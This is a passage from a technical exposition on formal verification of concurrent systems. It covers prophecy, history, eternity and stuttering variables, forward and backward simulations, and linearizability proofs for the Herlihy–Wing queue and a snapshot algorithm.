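The inverse is the function that removes the added variable. Each definition needs both the refinement mapping, which corresponds to H3 or P3, and the simulation, which corresponds to H4 or P4. Klarlund and Schneider had required only a forward simulation in their definition of added history information. Lynch and Vaandrager point out that adding a variable under that definition can change the visible behaviour.

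They then prove two equivalences:

- There is a forward simulation from the implementation to the specification exactly when there is a history relation from the implementation to some machine C and a refinement mapping from C to the specification.
- There is a backward simulation exactly when there is a prophecy relation to some machine C and a refinement mapping from C to the specification.

When we construct C from a simulation, its states are all pairs of an implementation state and a specification state that the simulation links. C can step from one pair to another if both machines can make the corresponding move with the same visible actions. The specification state in each pair is the added variable, and the mapping to the specification returns it.

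From the averages example, we get the machine that stores the count and the sum together with a list, which is the machine with the history variable h. For Late and Early, C has nine states:

- one for the start
- two for each displayed first bit, since 0 goes with 0(0) or 0(1), and 1 goes with 1(0) or 1(1)
- one for each of the four complete strings

The converse is easy because history relations and refinement mappings are forward simulations, and the composition of two forward simulations is a forward simulation. The same is true of prophecy relations and backward simulations. If a backward simulation is image-finite, then so is the corresponding prophecy relation. Image-finiteness thus serves the same purpose as the finiteness condition in P6.

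The translation also gives a short proof of completeness. First we unfold the implementation, replacing each state with the complete run that leads to it. The unfolding is a history relation, and exactly one run leads to each unfolded state. An earlier result then gives a backward simulation to the specification, which we split into a prophecy relation and a refinement mapping. For infinite traces, the specification must also have finite invisible nondeterminism. The proof does not need machine closure or internal continuity, because Lynch and Vaandrager's machines have no side conditions.

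For finite traces, the variables can also be added in the opposite order, with the prophecy first. Lynch and Vaandrager describe the *guess* of a machine, a mirror image of unfolding in which each state contains a complete finite run from that point on. The guess has the same finite traces as the original machine but no infinite ones, because each state already contains the last step of its run. The counter without a bound loses its endless run in the same way when we add *left*.

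### A guess that never changes

Hesselink objects to the finiteness requirement. A proof about a database might have to guess the sequence number of a future transaction. If the specification had to bound these numbers, it would limit how many transactions the database can ever perform, when it should require that the system can continue indefinitely. He therefore replaces prophecy variables with *eternity variables*, which take a value at the start of the run and keep it.

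An eternity variable m comes with a relation that determines which values of m each state allows. The enlarged machine contains only states with an allowed value of m, and otherwise works like the old one. Instead of P4 and P6, there is a single condition:

> For every run of the old machine, there is a value of m that all its states allow.

If this holds, the traces stay the same. We give each run of the old machine a value of m that all its states allow, and removing m from a run of the new machine gives a run of the old one. The proof does not use König's lemma, so m may have infinitely many possible values in a single state.

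The earlier counter has no bound but must stop. Let m be the number at which it stops. A state allows m if the number is at most m and, once the flag is done, equal to m. Every run stops, so every run has a suitable m. The refinement mapping to the version with left sets left to m minus the number. The counter can finish only when the number is m, and left is then 0, so the steps match. Hesselink's own example is almost the same counter, with a specification that picks the stopping number in its first step.

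If the counter is not required to stop, the condition on m fails for the run that counts forever, because no number is at least as large as every number in that run. We therefore learn, before using the variable, that it is not allowed.

One objection to the condition is that it is about whole runs, and simulations were meant to avoid reasoning about whole runs. Hesselink replies that the same objection applies to the definition of an invariant as a statement that is true in all reachable states, yet in practice people prove invariants step by step. He suggests adding a history variable that gradually approaches the value of m.

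For example, a counter might go up by ones and return to 0 infinitely often, without choosing its turning points in advance. The specification chooses each turning point before counting towards it. A history variable records the turning points in an array, and n is the number recorded so far. The proof uses an infinite list of numbers, m, whose first n entries must match those in the array. Entries in the array never change, and n grows without limit, so every run determines a suitable m. The rest of the proof needs only invariants and reasoning about single steps. A backward simulation that relates each counter value to every possible turning point would not be image-finite.

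Hesselink admits that this technique does not cover every case. His completeness proof uses a different kind of eternity variable, a complete run of the specification, so a convenient history variable may not exist.

### How far eternity variables go

Hesselink's completeness theorem requires neither machine closure nor finite invisible nondeterminism. It replaces internal continuity with a weaker condition, *preservation of quiescence*, which requires that whenever the implementation may stop for good, the specification may stop there too. If this condition holds and all the implementation's traces are traces of the specification, then a history variable, an eternity variable and a refinement mapping are enough to prove that the implementation refines the specification.

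The counter with the hidden flag still fails the condition. The implementation has a run that counts forever, and it could have stopped at any number along the way. The only matching run of the specification has the flag set to false and is not allowed to stop anywhere. Hesselink omitted the condition from an earlier version of the theorem, which he presented at a conference in 2002. He discovered the error a few weeks before the meeting, when the proceedings were already in print.

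In a later paper, Hesselink removes the condition and shows that the enlarged machine can depend on the implementation alone. He also adds history variables that introduce stuttering, for cases like the ten-second clock.

Hesselink (2022), in *Trylock, a case for temporal logic and eternity variables*, applies the method to a practical algorithm. A *trylock* is an operation in which one of several concurrent threads requests exclusive access to a resource and is either granted or refused it. The specification allows a refusal only if another thread already has access. The implementation follows an algorithm that Lamport published in 1987 and uses only ordinary reads and writes of shared variables.

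In the implementation, one thread can receive the answer "no" while two others are still competing, and the winner is whichever of them writes last to a certain shared variable. The specification must have picked the winner by then, so the proof needs information about the future. Hesselink chose an eternity variable because he considers prophecy variables restricted in applicability and their proof obligations rather complicated.

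Even when the winner is known in advance, the wrong thread often performs the decisive step, so the final refinement mapping lets two threads exchange roles. Hesselink checked the whole proof with PVS, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

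## A concurrent queue

In Hesselink's trylock, the winner may depend on a write that has not happened yet. The same difficulty arises in a queue of about seven lines of code that Maurice Herlihy and Jeannette Wing published in 1990, in *Linearizability: A Correctness Condition for Concurrent Objects*. Several processes can use this queue at once without locking it.

The queue consists of an array called items, whose slots all start out as null, and a counter called back, which starts at 0 and holds the number of the next free slot. Schellhorn, Derrick and Wehrheim (2014), in *A Sound and Complete Proof Technique for Linearizability of Concurrent Data Structures*, give code equivalent to the following:

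```
enqueue(x):
    i := back;  back := back + 1
    items[i] := x
    return

dequeue():
    repeat
        range := back
        for i = 0 to range − 1
            x := items[i];  items[i] := null
            if x ≠ null then return x
```

Each line is a single atomic step, but other processes can act between any two lines. An enqueuer reserves a slot and fills it later. A dequeuer reads `back` once, then goes through the slots from 0 upwards, swaps `null` into each and returns the first non-null value it gets. If it finds none, it starts again, so on an empty queue it loops until another process enqueues a value.

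The array is infinite and the queue never reuses a slot, so this code is impractical. Bouajjani, Emmi and colleagues (2017) note in *Proving linearizability using forward simulations* that the efficient queue LCRQ works on the same principle.

### When a concurrent queue is correct

If one process enqueues a while another enqueues b, either value may come out first. Herlihy and Wing call an object *linearizable* if its every operation appears to take effect at one instant between its call and its return. We can write this condition as a state machine. Its state is a list of values together with the status of each process, which is idle, waiting, or finished with a result. There are three kinds of step:

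- call: an idle process calls enqueue or dequeue and becomes waiting
- take effect: a waiting enqueue adds its value to the end of the list, or a waiting dequeue removes the first value and keeps it as its result, and the process becomes finished
- return: a finished process returns its result and becomes idle

Calls and returns are visible actions, and the step at which an operation takes effect is internal. A dequeue cannot take effect while the list is empty. The array queue is linearizable if every finite trace of it is also a trace of this machine.

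For example, suppose that process 1 enqueues a and returns. Process 2 then starts to enqueue b, and process 3 calls dequeue, which returns b. No queue may do this, because the enqueue of a took effect before process 2 made its call, so a was at the front. If the two enqueues had overlapped, returning b would have been correct.

Since the condition concerns only finite traces, it is a safety property. A dequeuer that loops forever does not violate it.

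### Two enqueues and a slow dequeuer

Now let P enqueue a, let Q enqueue b, and let D dequeue:

| Step | slot 0 | slot 1 | D looks next at |
|---|---|---|---|
| P reserves slot 0 and Q reserves slot 1 | null | null | |
| D reads back = 2 and finds slot 0 empty | null | null | slot 1 |
| P writes a and returns | a | null | slot 1 |
| Q writes b and returns | a | b | slot 1 |

The run can continue in at least two ways:

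- D takes its next step, finds b in slot 1 and returns it.
- D pauses while another process, E, dequeues twice. E starts at slot 0 each time and returns a, then b.

What is the state of the specification just before this fork? Both enqueues have returned, so both have taken effect. D's dequeue may or may not have taken effect already. This leaves four states, and none of them can match both continuations:

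| State of the specification | D returns b | E returns a, then b |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨a, b⟩, D waiting | no, a is in front | yes |
| ⟨b, a⟩, D waiting | yes | no |
| ⟨a⟩, D finished with b | yes | no, b is gone |
| ⟨b⟩, D finished with a | no | no, a is gone |

In the second row, E can get a only after D's dequeue has taken b, and then E cannot get b as well. E has to dequeue twice because ⟨b, a⟩ would still be possible if it dequeued only once.

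A refinement mapping would have to send the state before the fork to one of these four. A history variable does not help, because the two continuations have the same past. So no function of the present and past state gives the abstract queue. A forward simulation would have to link the state to at least one of the four, and every linked state would have to match both continuations, so the table rules that out too.

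One might still hope that an enqueue always takes effect at the same line of its code, but Bouajjani and colleagues show with two short runs that neither line works:

- P reserves slot 0, Q reserves slot 1 and writes b, and a dequeuer returns b. If enqueues took effect when they reserved their slots, a would be in front.
- P and Q reserve the same slots, Q writes b, P writes a, and then a new dequeuer returns a. If enqueues took effect when they wrote their values, b would be in front.

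The dequeue causes no such trouble. We can always say that it takes effect when it swaps a value out of the array.

### Which came first, the queue or the prophecy?

In his note on his paper with Abadi, Lamport recalls that prophecy variables began with a simple example from Jim Saxe. Saxe devised a more complicated rule for refinement mappings to handle it, and Lamport introduced prophecy variables to avoid that rule. Only then did he remember the queue, the "problematic example" of Herlihy and Wing, and see that prophecy variables could handle it too. According to Lamport, Nancy Lynch later rediscovered Saxe's rule and used it to eliminate prophecy variables from proofs, so the rule was presumably a form of backward simulation. *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!*, a Surfing Complexity blog post that explains the queue in detail, instead presents the queue as the example that motivated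 prophecy variables.

Lamport gives the prophecy proof for the queue in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*. According to Surfing Complexity, the added variable is a list that predicts which values the dequeuers will take, in order. Each call to enqueue adds one prediction to the end of the list, which can be any value, not necessarily the one being enqueued. A dequeuer can take a value only if it matches the first prediction on the list, and the same step removes that prediction.

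Every possible order of dequeues agrees with some list of predictions, so the new variable removes no traces. If the values are letters, there are only finitely many lists of each length, as P6 requires. A wrong prediction can block the dequeuers forever, but the original queue could still have produced the run up to that point.

At the fork, the list contains two predictions. If they are b and a, E cannot take a until D has taken b, and the refinement mapping returns ⟨b, a⟩. If they are a and b, D has to wait for E, and the mapping returns ⟨a, b⟩. If they are c and c, no process can take anything, so either order works.

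### Reading the queue off its possible futures

Herlihy and Wing's proof is much longer than the queue's code. Jayanti, Jayanti and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Technique for Machine-Certified Proofs of Linearizable Algorithms*, report that its invariant has eighteen lines and that the argument fills a 14-page technical report. Schellhorn and colleagues add that the proof's relation is not a simulation, so Herlihy and Wing also needed queue-specific lemmas about whole runs.

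Checking runs one by one is not a practical alternative. Two processes that take t steps in total can interleave in up to 2ᵗ ways, and Jayanti and colleagues note that deciding whether a single run is linearizable is NP-hard.

Schellhorn and colleagues prove the queue correct with a backward simulation. They also prove that an object is linearizable if and only if there is a backward simulation from it to the three-step machine above, provided both machines record the calls and returns so far.

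The simulation relates each state of a linearizable object to every reachable specification state with the same record. B1 holds because the object is linearizable. B2 and B3 follow by nearly the same argument that Lynch and Vaandrager used for machines in which exactly one run leads to each state, except that here each state only needs to contain its own trace. The relation need not be image-finite because only finite traces matter.

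This relation ignores the array, so checking B1 for it amounts to proving linearizability directly. For an actual proof, Schellhorn and colleagues recommend a smaller relation, which they find by considering what future dequeuers could observe. From a given state of the array queue, we let new dequeuers run, unfinished dequeuers finish, and enqueuers that have reserved a slot fill it, in any order, until the array is empty. The relation links the state to every list of values that can come out in this way. At our fork, these lists are ⟨a, b⟩ and ⟨b, a⟩.

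Their own example is a state with a in slot 0 and c in slot 2. An enqueuer has reserved slot 1 for b but not yet written it, and a dequeuer is about to look at slot 1. The relation links this state to six lists:

- ⟨a, c⟩ and ⟨c, a⟩, if the enqueue of b has not taken effect
- ⟨a, b, c⟩, ⟨a, c, b⟩, ⟨b, a, c⟩ and ⟨c, a, b⟩, if it has

The list ⟨b, c, a⟩ is impossible. Only the dequeuer that has already passed slot 0 can take b before a, and the next dequeuer has to start at slot 0, where it finds a.

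Most steps of the algorithm are easy to check because they do not change which lists can come out. The hardest to check is the step in which an enqueuer reserves a slot. Suppose that the array contains only a, that one process has reserved a slot for b, and that another now reserves a slot for c. After this step, the relation links the state to ⟨a, c, b⟩, among others. The specification can reach this list only from ⟨a⟩, by enqueuing c and then b. The single step of the process enqueuing c therefore matches two steps of the specification, one of which belongs to the process enqueuing b.

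Schellhorn and colleagues checked the queue proof and the general theorem with KIV, an interactive theorem prover. They describe their queue proof as the first mechanised one for this queue. It uses about 2,000 rewrite rules, 1,500 of them from KIV's standard library.

The University of Augsburg's project page, *Verification of Herlihy & Wing's Queue*, describes a difficulty in the proof. When the array is empty, the lists that can come out are those made from the values of unfinished enqueues, in any order. This is obvious, but the usual induction fails because filling a slot makes the array non-empty, so the induction hypothesis no longer applies. The proof therefore needed a more general statement about the last element of any list.

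By the time of the survey *Verifying linearizability* (2014), two formal proofs for the queue were known besides Herlihy and Wing's. The other, described in *Aspect-oriented linearizability proofs* (2015), replaces linearizability with four separate properties, one of which is that elements never leave the queue out of order. It uses neither a simulation nor points at which operations take effect.

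### Enqueues without an order

Bouajjani and colleagues prove the queue correct with a forward simulation, which they consider easier to automate. They handle the fork by changing the specification. A forward simulation exists if the specification is deterministic and the implementation is correct, but the three-step machine is not deterministic, because the same calls and returns can lead to four states at the fork.

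To obtain a deterministic machine, they make the swap in which a dequeuer gets its value visible, and they replace the list with a partial order. The new state contains a set of enqueues whose values are still in the queue, and some pairs of them have an order while others do not. It changes as follows:

- When a process calls enqueue, the new enqueue joins the set and comes after every enqueue in the set that has already returned.
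- When an enqueue returns, the machine marks it as completed.
- When a dequeue takes effect, it removes any enqueue that has no other enqueue before it, and gets its value.

At our fork, the enqueues of a and b overlapped, so neither comes before the other. D may take b, or E may take a and then b. The machine leaves their order open until a dequeue determines it. If P had returned before Q made its call, a would have come before b, and only a could have come out first.

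Bouajjani and colleagues assume that no value enters the queue twice, so each dequeued value identifies the enqueue it came from. This loses no generality for algorithms whose behaviour does not depend on the values. With this assumption, the machine is deterministic. They also prove that the machine allows exactly the same calls and returns as the ordinary queue.

The forward simulation relates a state of the array queue to every partial order that obeys three rules. Each partial order includes the enqueues whose values are in the array and those that have not yet written their values.

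- **Unfinished enqueues:** no enqueue comes after one that has not returned.
- **Slot order:** an enqueue with a higher slot never comes before one with a lower slot.
- **Passed slots:** if a dequeuer has found a slot empty and may still reach a higher slot on the same pass, the enqueue in the lower slot does not come before the one in the higher slot.

At the fork, the rule about slot order prevents b from coming before a. Since D has passed slot 0 and is about to look at slot 1, the rule about passed slots prevents a from coming before b.

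The main step to check is the one in which a dequeuer takes a value. The specification can match this step only if no enqueue comes before the one that supplied the value. By the rule about slot order, enqueues with higher slots do not come before it. Enqueues with lower slots do not either, because the dequeuer has passed those slots. Enqueues that have not reserved a slot are unfinished, so nothing comes after them.

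The other internal steps match no step of the specification, so we have to check that they do not exclude any partial order that the relation already allowed. When a dequeuer finds a slot empty, the rule about passed slots starts to apply to that slot. If an enqueuer has reserved the slot but not yet written its value, the enqueue is unfinished and nothing comes after it anyway, so the rule excludes nothing new.

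The argument takes less than two pages on paper, not counting the proof that the two specifications agree, but it depends on knowing where dequeues take effect. According to Bouajjani and colleagues, that point is fixed in every queue implementation they are aware of, but not for the pop operations of the Time-Stamped Stack. For that stack, they use the step that settles which value the pop will return, together with a more complicated partial order.

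*Proving Linearizability Using Partial Orders (Extended Version)* (2017) also leaves the enqueues partly unordered, but builds up the order in an annotated version of the program. When a dequeuer takes a value, an added line of code orders that value's enqueue before every enqueue whose value has not yet been taken. In our run, D's swap would put b before a.

### Keeping every possible state

Jayanti and colleagues keep the ordinary specification and add a single history variable to the implementation. This variable, M, is the set of all states that the three-step machine could be in, given the calls and returns so far. It is a version of the set-of-candidates construction that He and colleagues used for data types. M starts with only the initial state and changes as follows:

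- When a process calls an operation, it becomes waiting in every member of M.
- When a process returns a result, M loses every member in which the process has not finished with that result. In the remaining members, the process becomes idle.
- At every step, including internal ones, M also gains every state that results from letting some of the waiting operations take effect, in any order.

Jayanti and colleagues prove that an object is linearizable if and only if M is never empty. At any moment, M is the set of states in which a run of the specification with the same calls and returns can end, so it is empty exactly when no such run exists.

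In our run, M contains all four states from the table at the fork. It then changes as follows:

| Event | Members of M afterwards |
|---|---|
| D returns b | ⟨a⟩ |
| or: E calls dequeue and returns a | ⟨b⟩ with D waiting, ⟨⟩ with D finished with b |
| then: E calls dequeue again and returns b | ⟨⟩ with D waiting |

We prove that M never becomes empty by an ordinary invariant argument, but we have to strengthen the statement, as we did for the averages. If we know only that M is not empty at the fork, its only member might be ⟨a, b⟩ with D waiting. M would then gain the state in which D has taken a, but none in which D has taken b, so it would be empty once D returned b. The invariant therefore has to specify which states M contains for each state of the array.

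A proof may also track only a subset of the members, as long as the subset never becomes empty. If tracking a single member is always enough, the object satisfies a stricter condition, *strong linearizability*, which matters for programs that must keep data secret.

Jayanti and colleagues verified their proof for the queue with TLAPS, the proof checker for Lamport's specification language. They argue that their method is easier to learn than that of Schellhorn and colleagues because it requires familiarity only with invariants.

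### Why these proofs need no prophecy

A prophecy variable helps when a proof requires choosing a single list at the fork. The partial order is a single state that permits both continuations, while M contains at least one state for each. Both depend only on past events, so neither has to include a guess about the future. A swap or a return removes the alternatives it rules out.

For a linearizable object, M is also the set of states that the largest backward simulation of Schellhorn and colleagues links to the current record. To use that simulation, we check that every linked state could have come from an earlier linked state, whereas we compute M forwards and check that it isn't empty.

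These proofs move the backward reasoning into a step that needs doing only once. There is no forward simulation from the partial-order machine to the ordinary queue, because composing it with the one from the array queue to the partial-order machine would give a forward simulation from the array queue to the ordinary queue, which the fork rules out. The proof that the two specifications agree therefore needs another kind of argument, but it covers every queue at once. Similarly, the proof of the theorem about M constructs a complete run of the specification by choosing a member at the end and working out how the specification could have reached it.

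### Results from 2025 and 2026

TLAPS checked the invariant in the queue proof of Jayanti and colleagues, but the theorem that the invariant implies linearizability still had only a paper proof. In *Mechanized Metatheory of Forward Reasoning for End-to-End Linearizability Proofs*, Kent, Yavuz and Jayanti (2025) formalised the method in the proof assistant Rocq and gave machine-checked proofs that it is sound and complete. They then used it to verify a simple concurrent register from end to end.

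*A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects* (2026) uses forward simulations to compare concurrent objects. It constructs a forward simulation from the Herlihy–Wing queue to a universal queue object, used in place of the ordinary specification, and writes the relation as a conjunction of invariants. There is also a forward simulation from the Herlihy–Wing queue to the time-stamped queue, which orders its elements by time stamps, but none in the opposite direction. Forward simulation therefore distinguishes between the two queues, although both are linearizable.

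## A snapshot of a shared array

Lamport and Merz admit that the prophecy variables of 1988 were difficult to use. Finding the right variable was hard even in simple examples, and they never managed it for a realistic example. It is difficult because one has to reason backwards from the future, as in P4.

Martín Abadi tried to make these variables easier to use in *The Prophecy of Undo* (2015). Lamport and Merz found his techniques hard to understand and the variables still too hard to use, but his paper prompted them to look for a new kind of prophecy variable. Their variable predicts which of several kinds of step will happen next. For example, if each kind of step sends a different message, the variable predicts which message will be sent next.

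### Do or undo

Their simplest example uses machine A, which computes averages from a count and a sum. This time the variable in is hidden too, so an observer sees only the averages. A is the specification, and the implementation is the same machine with one more kind of step:

- undo: in ≠ rdy, in′ = rdy, and out, num and sum stay the same

An undo discards the pending input. It does not change out, so the two machines have the same traces.

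However, there is no refinement mapping, even with a history variable. Suppose the implementation has just received 3 as its first input. If the mapping also gives A a pending 3, it fails when the implementation undoes the 3 and receives 5, because A can remove the 3 only by producing an output. If the mapping leaves A without an input, it fails when the implementation outputs 3, because A cannot produce an output yet.

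We therefore add a variable p that predicts whether the next output or undo will be an output or an undo:

- start: p is do or undo
- input: as before, and p stays the same
- output: as before, but only if p = do, and p′ is do or undo
- undo: as before, but only if p = undo, and p′ is do or undo

The mapping sets A's in to rdy if p is undo, and otherwise to the implementation's in. The other variables stay the same. A run in which the machine undoes its first input looks like this:

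| Step | in | out | p | A's in | A's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | rdy | 0 | undo | rdy | |
| input 3 | 3 | 0 | undo | rdy | stuttering |
| undo | rdy | 0 | do | rdy | stuttering |
| input 5 | 5 | 0 | do | 5 | input |
| output | rdy | 5 | do | rdy | output |

The machine makes a new prediction only when in becomes rdy, so the new prediction never changes A's in.

The general rule applies to any machine whose steps include a kind Aᵢ for each i in some set P:

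- At the start, p may be any element of P.
- A step of kind Aᵢ can happen only if p = i, and p′ may be any element of P.
- Every other step leaves p unchanged.

Adding p creates no new traces, because the rule only adds conditions to the old steps. To show that it removes none, take any run of the old machine. At each moment, let p be the i of the next Aᵢ step, or any element of P if no such step follows. Then p = i whenever an Aᵢ step occurs, and that step can set p to the next prediction because p′ may be anything in P.

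This argument does not use König's lemma, so P may be infinite. In an example from Lamport and Merz's 2017 guide, a system repeatedly sends an integer and receives it. The specification picks the next integer when the previous one is received, while the implementation picks it on sending. The variable p predicts the next integer, so it can have infinitely many values in the same state, which P6 forbids. Every run of this system has suitable predictions, so adding p removes none of them. The unbounded counter lost its endless run because no value of the variable left suited that run.

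Lamport and Merz point out that the averages example does not need a prophecy. Since inputs are hidden, A could wait to take its input until the implementation is about to produce an output, much as Early could delay a single secret pick. They doubt this would work in realistic examples.

### Predictions that cannot come true

A counter x starts at 0 and each step adds 1. We add a variable p that predicts either *go*, a counting step, or *stop*, an impossible step. If p ever becomes *stop*, the counter stutters for ever. This is harmless because the original counter could also stop at any time, and p can be *go* throughout any run that keeps counting.

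If a liveness condition requires the counter to count forever, then p can never become stop in a run that satisfies it. The traces are again the same, but the new machine is not machine closed, because its step rules allow a prediction that its liveness condition forbids. Lamport and Merz call such a machine weird and advise against describing a real system with one except in rare cases. They consider the weirdness harmless here because the machine exists only for the proof.

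Hesselink's doomsday prophet also predicted a moment when the machine would have to stop, but none of the predictions it allowed let the machine run for ever.

### Several predictions at once

A machine may need to predict more than one step. Suppose that the averages machine keeps its unprocessed inputs in a queue, and that an undo throws away the input at the front. Now p is a list with one prediction for each waiting input:

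- An input adds an integer to the end of the queue and either do or undo to the end of p.
- An output or undo must agree with the first prediction in p, and removes it.

The mapping keeps only the inputs whose prediction is *do*. For example, if the queue is ⟨3, 2, 1, 4, 7⟩ and the predictions are *do*, *undo*, *undo*, *do* and *undo*, A's queue is ⟨3, 4⟩. The list of predicted values in Lamport's proof for the Herlihy–Wing queue works the same way.

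If the machine can process its inputs in any order, the predictions need no order either, and p assigns one prediction to each waiting input. In the 2017 guide, Lamport and Merz give an example of this kind, based on one of Abadi's. A sender chooses values to send later, and the implementation may discard any group of them in a single undo. The undo can happen only if p predicted undo for every value in the group. Abadi described his example as a highly simplified version of a real system whose implementation had an undo operation that its specification lacked.

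A machine can also hold one prediction for each process, or keep its predictions in any other data structure. A new prediction must be free to take any value in P. The step that fulfils a prediction must remove it, but may make a new one. Steps may also drop unfulfilled predictions. The guide turns these rules into formulas that engineers can check with TLC, a program that explores the states of a small version of a machine. The main formula requires that, for every step the original machine can take, some prediction allows it.

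### Variables that only add steps

The prophecy variables of 1988 could also add stuttering steps to a machine, which is why P2 and P4 needed relaxed forms. Lamport and Merz use a separate *stuttering variable* s for this, which is normally 0. To add k stuttering steps after a certain kind of step, we let that step set s to k. While s is above 0, the machine can only subtract 1 from it.

We can also add stuttering steps before a step, as long as the machine starts counting only when the step is possible. This gives the hour clock the minutes required to implement the taped clock. Before each change of the hour, we add 59 stuttering steps in which s counts up from 1 to 59, and the change sets s back to 0. The mapping sets min to s.

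The traces stay the same as long as every such count ends. In rare cases, the specification must keep changing its internal state after the implementation has stopped. This requires an *infinite stuttering variable*, which keeps changing forever. The 2017 guide by Lamport and Merz gives the example of a server that keeps looking for input that never arrives, implemented by one that just waits.

### What a snapshot must return

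Lamport and Merz apply these variables to a simplified version of an algorithm that Yehuda Afek and colleagues published in 1993. Several writers share an array in which each has its own register. A reader must return a *snapshot*, the contents of all the registers at one instant between the call of the read and its return, but it can read only one register at a time.

Suppose two registers both contain *old*. A reader finds *old* in register 1. Writer 1 then writes *new* to register 1, writer 2 writes *new* to register 2, and the reader finds *new* in register 2. The result (old, new) is wrong because the array never held those values at the same time. It went from (old, old) to (new, old) to (new, new).

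In the simplified algorithm, each register contains a value and the number of times its writer has written to it. The reader goes through all the registers twice. If it finds the same values and numbers both times, it returns the values. Otherwise, it starts again.

This is correct because the numbers never decrease. If a register has the same number on both passes, nobody wrote to it in between. All the values the reader found were therefore in the array together when the first pass ended. Without the numbers, a register could change and change back unnoticed.

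In the simplified algorithm, a reader may have to restart forever if writers keep interfering, so the algorithm satisfies only the safety part of the specification. The full algorithm gives the reader another way to finish, and Lamport and Merz say that the same method works for it.

### One read, two possible moments

The specification is the three-step machine from the previous section, with an array instead of a queue. A read takes effect by copying the whole array in one internal step. Now consider this run:

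| Step | register 1 | register 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the reader finds old in both registers on its first pass | old | old |
| the reader finds old in register 1 on its second pass | old | old |
| writer 1 writes new and returns | new | old |

The run can continue in at least two ways:

- The reader finds old in register 2 and returns (old, old).
- Writer 2 writes new. The reader finds new in register 2, starts again, finds new in both registers twice and returns (new, new).

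Writer 1 has returned, so its write has taken effect and the specification's array is (new, old). The read may or may not have taken effect. No state of the specification can match both continuations:

| The read in the specification | returns (old, old) | returns (new, new) |
|---|---|---|
| waiting | no, register 1 is already new | yes |
| finished with (old, old) | yes | no |
| finished with (new, old) | no | no |

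So whether the read took effect before or after writer 1's write depends on what writer 2 does next. As with the queue, this rules out a forward simulation, and a refinement mapping even with a history variable.

### Choosing the result at the end

Lamport and Merz could have added a prophecy variable to the algorithm itself, but they wrote a second specification that chooses the result of a read as late as possible. For each read in progress, it keeps a list of the arrays that have existed since the read began. Each write adds the new array to every list, and a read may return any array on its list.

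When the run above reaches the fork, the list is ⟨(old, old), (new, old)⟩. In the first continuation, the read returns the first entry. In the second, writer 2 adds (new, new) to the list, and the read returns that entry.

To prove that the algorithm implements this second specification, we add a history variable that keeps the same lists. The main task is to show that when the reader's two passes agree, the values it read are on its list. This follows from the argument about the moment the first pass ended, so the proof doesn't need a prophecy variable.

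We use the prophecy variable to prove that the second specification implements the first. For each read in progress, it predicts which position in the list holds the array value that the read will return. To apply the rule, we split the returning step into a separate case for each position. The prediction can be any positive integer because any number of writes can happen during a read.

A read with prediction 1 takes effect immediately after its call. A read with a higher prediction takes effect immediately after the write that adds the predicted entry to the read's list. In our run, the prediction is 1 in the first continuation, so the read takes effect before writer 1's write. In the second, the prediction is 3, so the read takes effect after writer 2's write.

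In the first specification, taking effect is a separate step, so a stuttering variable s must add steps to match it. It adds one stuttering step after the call of a read with prediction 1. After a write, it adds one for each read whose predicted entry has just appeared. In that case s contains the set of those readers, and each stuttering step removes one.

TLC can check both parts. Lamport and Merz report that it took about ten hours on a laptop from around 2012 to check that the algorithm implements the second specification. The run covered two readers, two writers and two possible register values, with at most three writes by each writer. This is strong evidence against mistakes in the algorithm and the mapping, but it is not a proof for larger systems.

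The MIT handout's advice to confine backward reasoning to a proof between two short specifications applies here too. Specifications are usually much simpler than algorithms, and proofs of other snapshot algorithms can use the second specification without repeating the prophecy proof. However, the second specification stores far more than a reasonable implementation would, so the algorithm's proof needs a history variable, which is much easier to add than a prophecy variable.

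Lamport and Merz suggest the same approach for the Herlihy–Wing queue, with a partially ordered set of elements as the intermediate step. To show that this set implements the ordinary queue, they would add a prophecy variable that predicts the order in which elements will leave the queue. This variable could supply the backward argument that Bouajjani and colleagues needed to connect their partial orders to the ordinary queue.

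### Predictions fixed at the start

Whether a run will ever end depends on the whole run rather than any single step. Lamport and Merz make such predictions with a *prophecy constant*, which keeps the same value throughout the run. It needs no new theory, because it is an ordinary logical constant. To show that every run with some suitable n satisfies the specification, we take an arbitrary n and prove that every run for which n is suitable satisfies it.

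For the counter that has no bound but must stop, the proof is nearly the same as with an eternity variable, and left is again n minus the current number. But n can be any number at least as large as every value of the counter, not only the number at which it stops, because the specification may stop early.

The counter with the hidden flag is just as simple, although the 1988 variables cannot handle it and Hesselink's completeness theorem does not cover it. We let the constant be true for the runs that stop and false for the others, and set the flag to the constant.

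Lamport and Merz consider eternity variables essentially a special case of prophecy constants. As a rule of thumb, they recommend prophecy variables for predicting which of several things will happen next, and prophecy constants for predicting what will eventually happen.

### Are these variables enough?

Lamport and Merz sketch a proof that, whenever one machine implements another, we can obtain a refinement mapping by adding history variables, stuttering variables and either prophecy constants or prophecy variables. The implementation may have any side condition. They assume only that the language can express the variables and the proof and, in a footnote, that the implementation's runs form a set. They expect the second assumption to make no difference in practice.

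The proof with a constant works as follows:

- If the implementation can halt, add an infinite stuttering variable so that it no longer does.
- Add a history variable h that counts the steps.
- Let the constant σ be a complete run of the implementation, so that the current state is always the state at position h in σ.
- Because the implementation is correct, the specification has a run with the same trace as σ. Choose one for each σ.
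- The mapping returns the state that the chosen run has reached. A stuttering variable makes the visible changes in the two runs line up.

A prophecy variable p can replace the constant. It contains an infinite list of predicted states, one for each future step, while a history variable records the run so far. The recorded past followed by the predictions gives σ. A wrong prediction makes the machine halt, but the infinite stuttering variable rules out halting, so the proof can ignore such runs.

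The theorem of 1988 needed three hypotheses that this one does not:

| Hypothesis in 1988 | Why the proof with a constant does without it |
|---|---|
| The implementation is machine closed. | σ already satisfies the side condition, so the mapping only has to match steps from permitted runs. |
| The specification has finite invisible nondeterminism. | Each run supplies its own σ, so there may be infinitely many predictions. |
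| The specification is internally continuous. | The chosen run of the specification is a complete permitted run, so the proof never has to assemble one from finite pieces. |

The first step also removes the need for Hesselink's preservation of quiescence.

However, the proof doesn't help us find a mapping in practice. In it, we choose a matching run of the specification for each σ, and that run exists only because we assumed that the implementation is correct. Lamport and Merz warn that a proof imitating this construction would just be reasoning about whole runs disguised as reasoning about states, which would defeat the purpose of refinement mappings.

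## Prophecy inside program proofs

All the predictions so far were extra components of a state machine. Proofs about real code often start from the code itself and use *Hoare logic*, in which {P} e {Q} means that if P holds when the code e starts, then e runs without errors, and Q holds if e finishes. Owicki and Gries developed history variables for Hoare logic, but prophecy variables were added much later. In *The Future is Ours*, Jung, Lepigre and colleagues (2020) knew of only two earlier attempts to add them, and found the same mistake in the main example of both.

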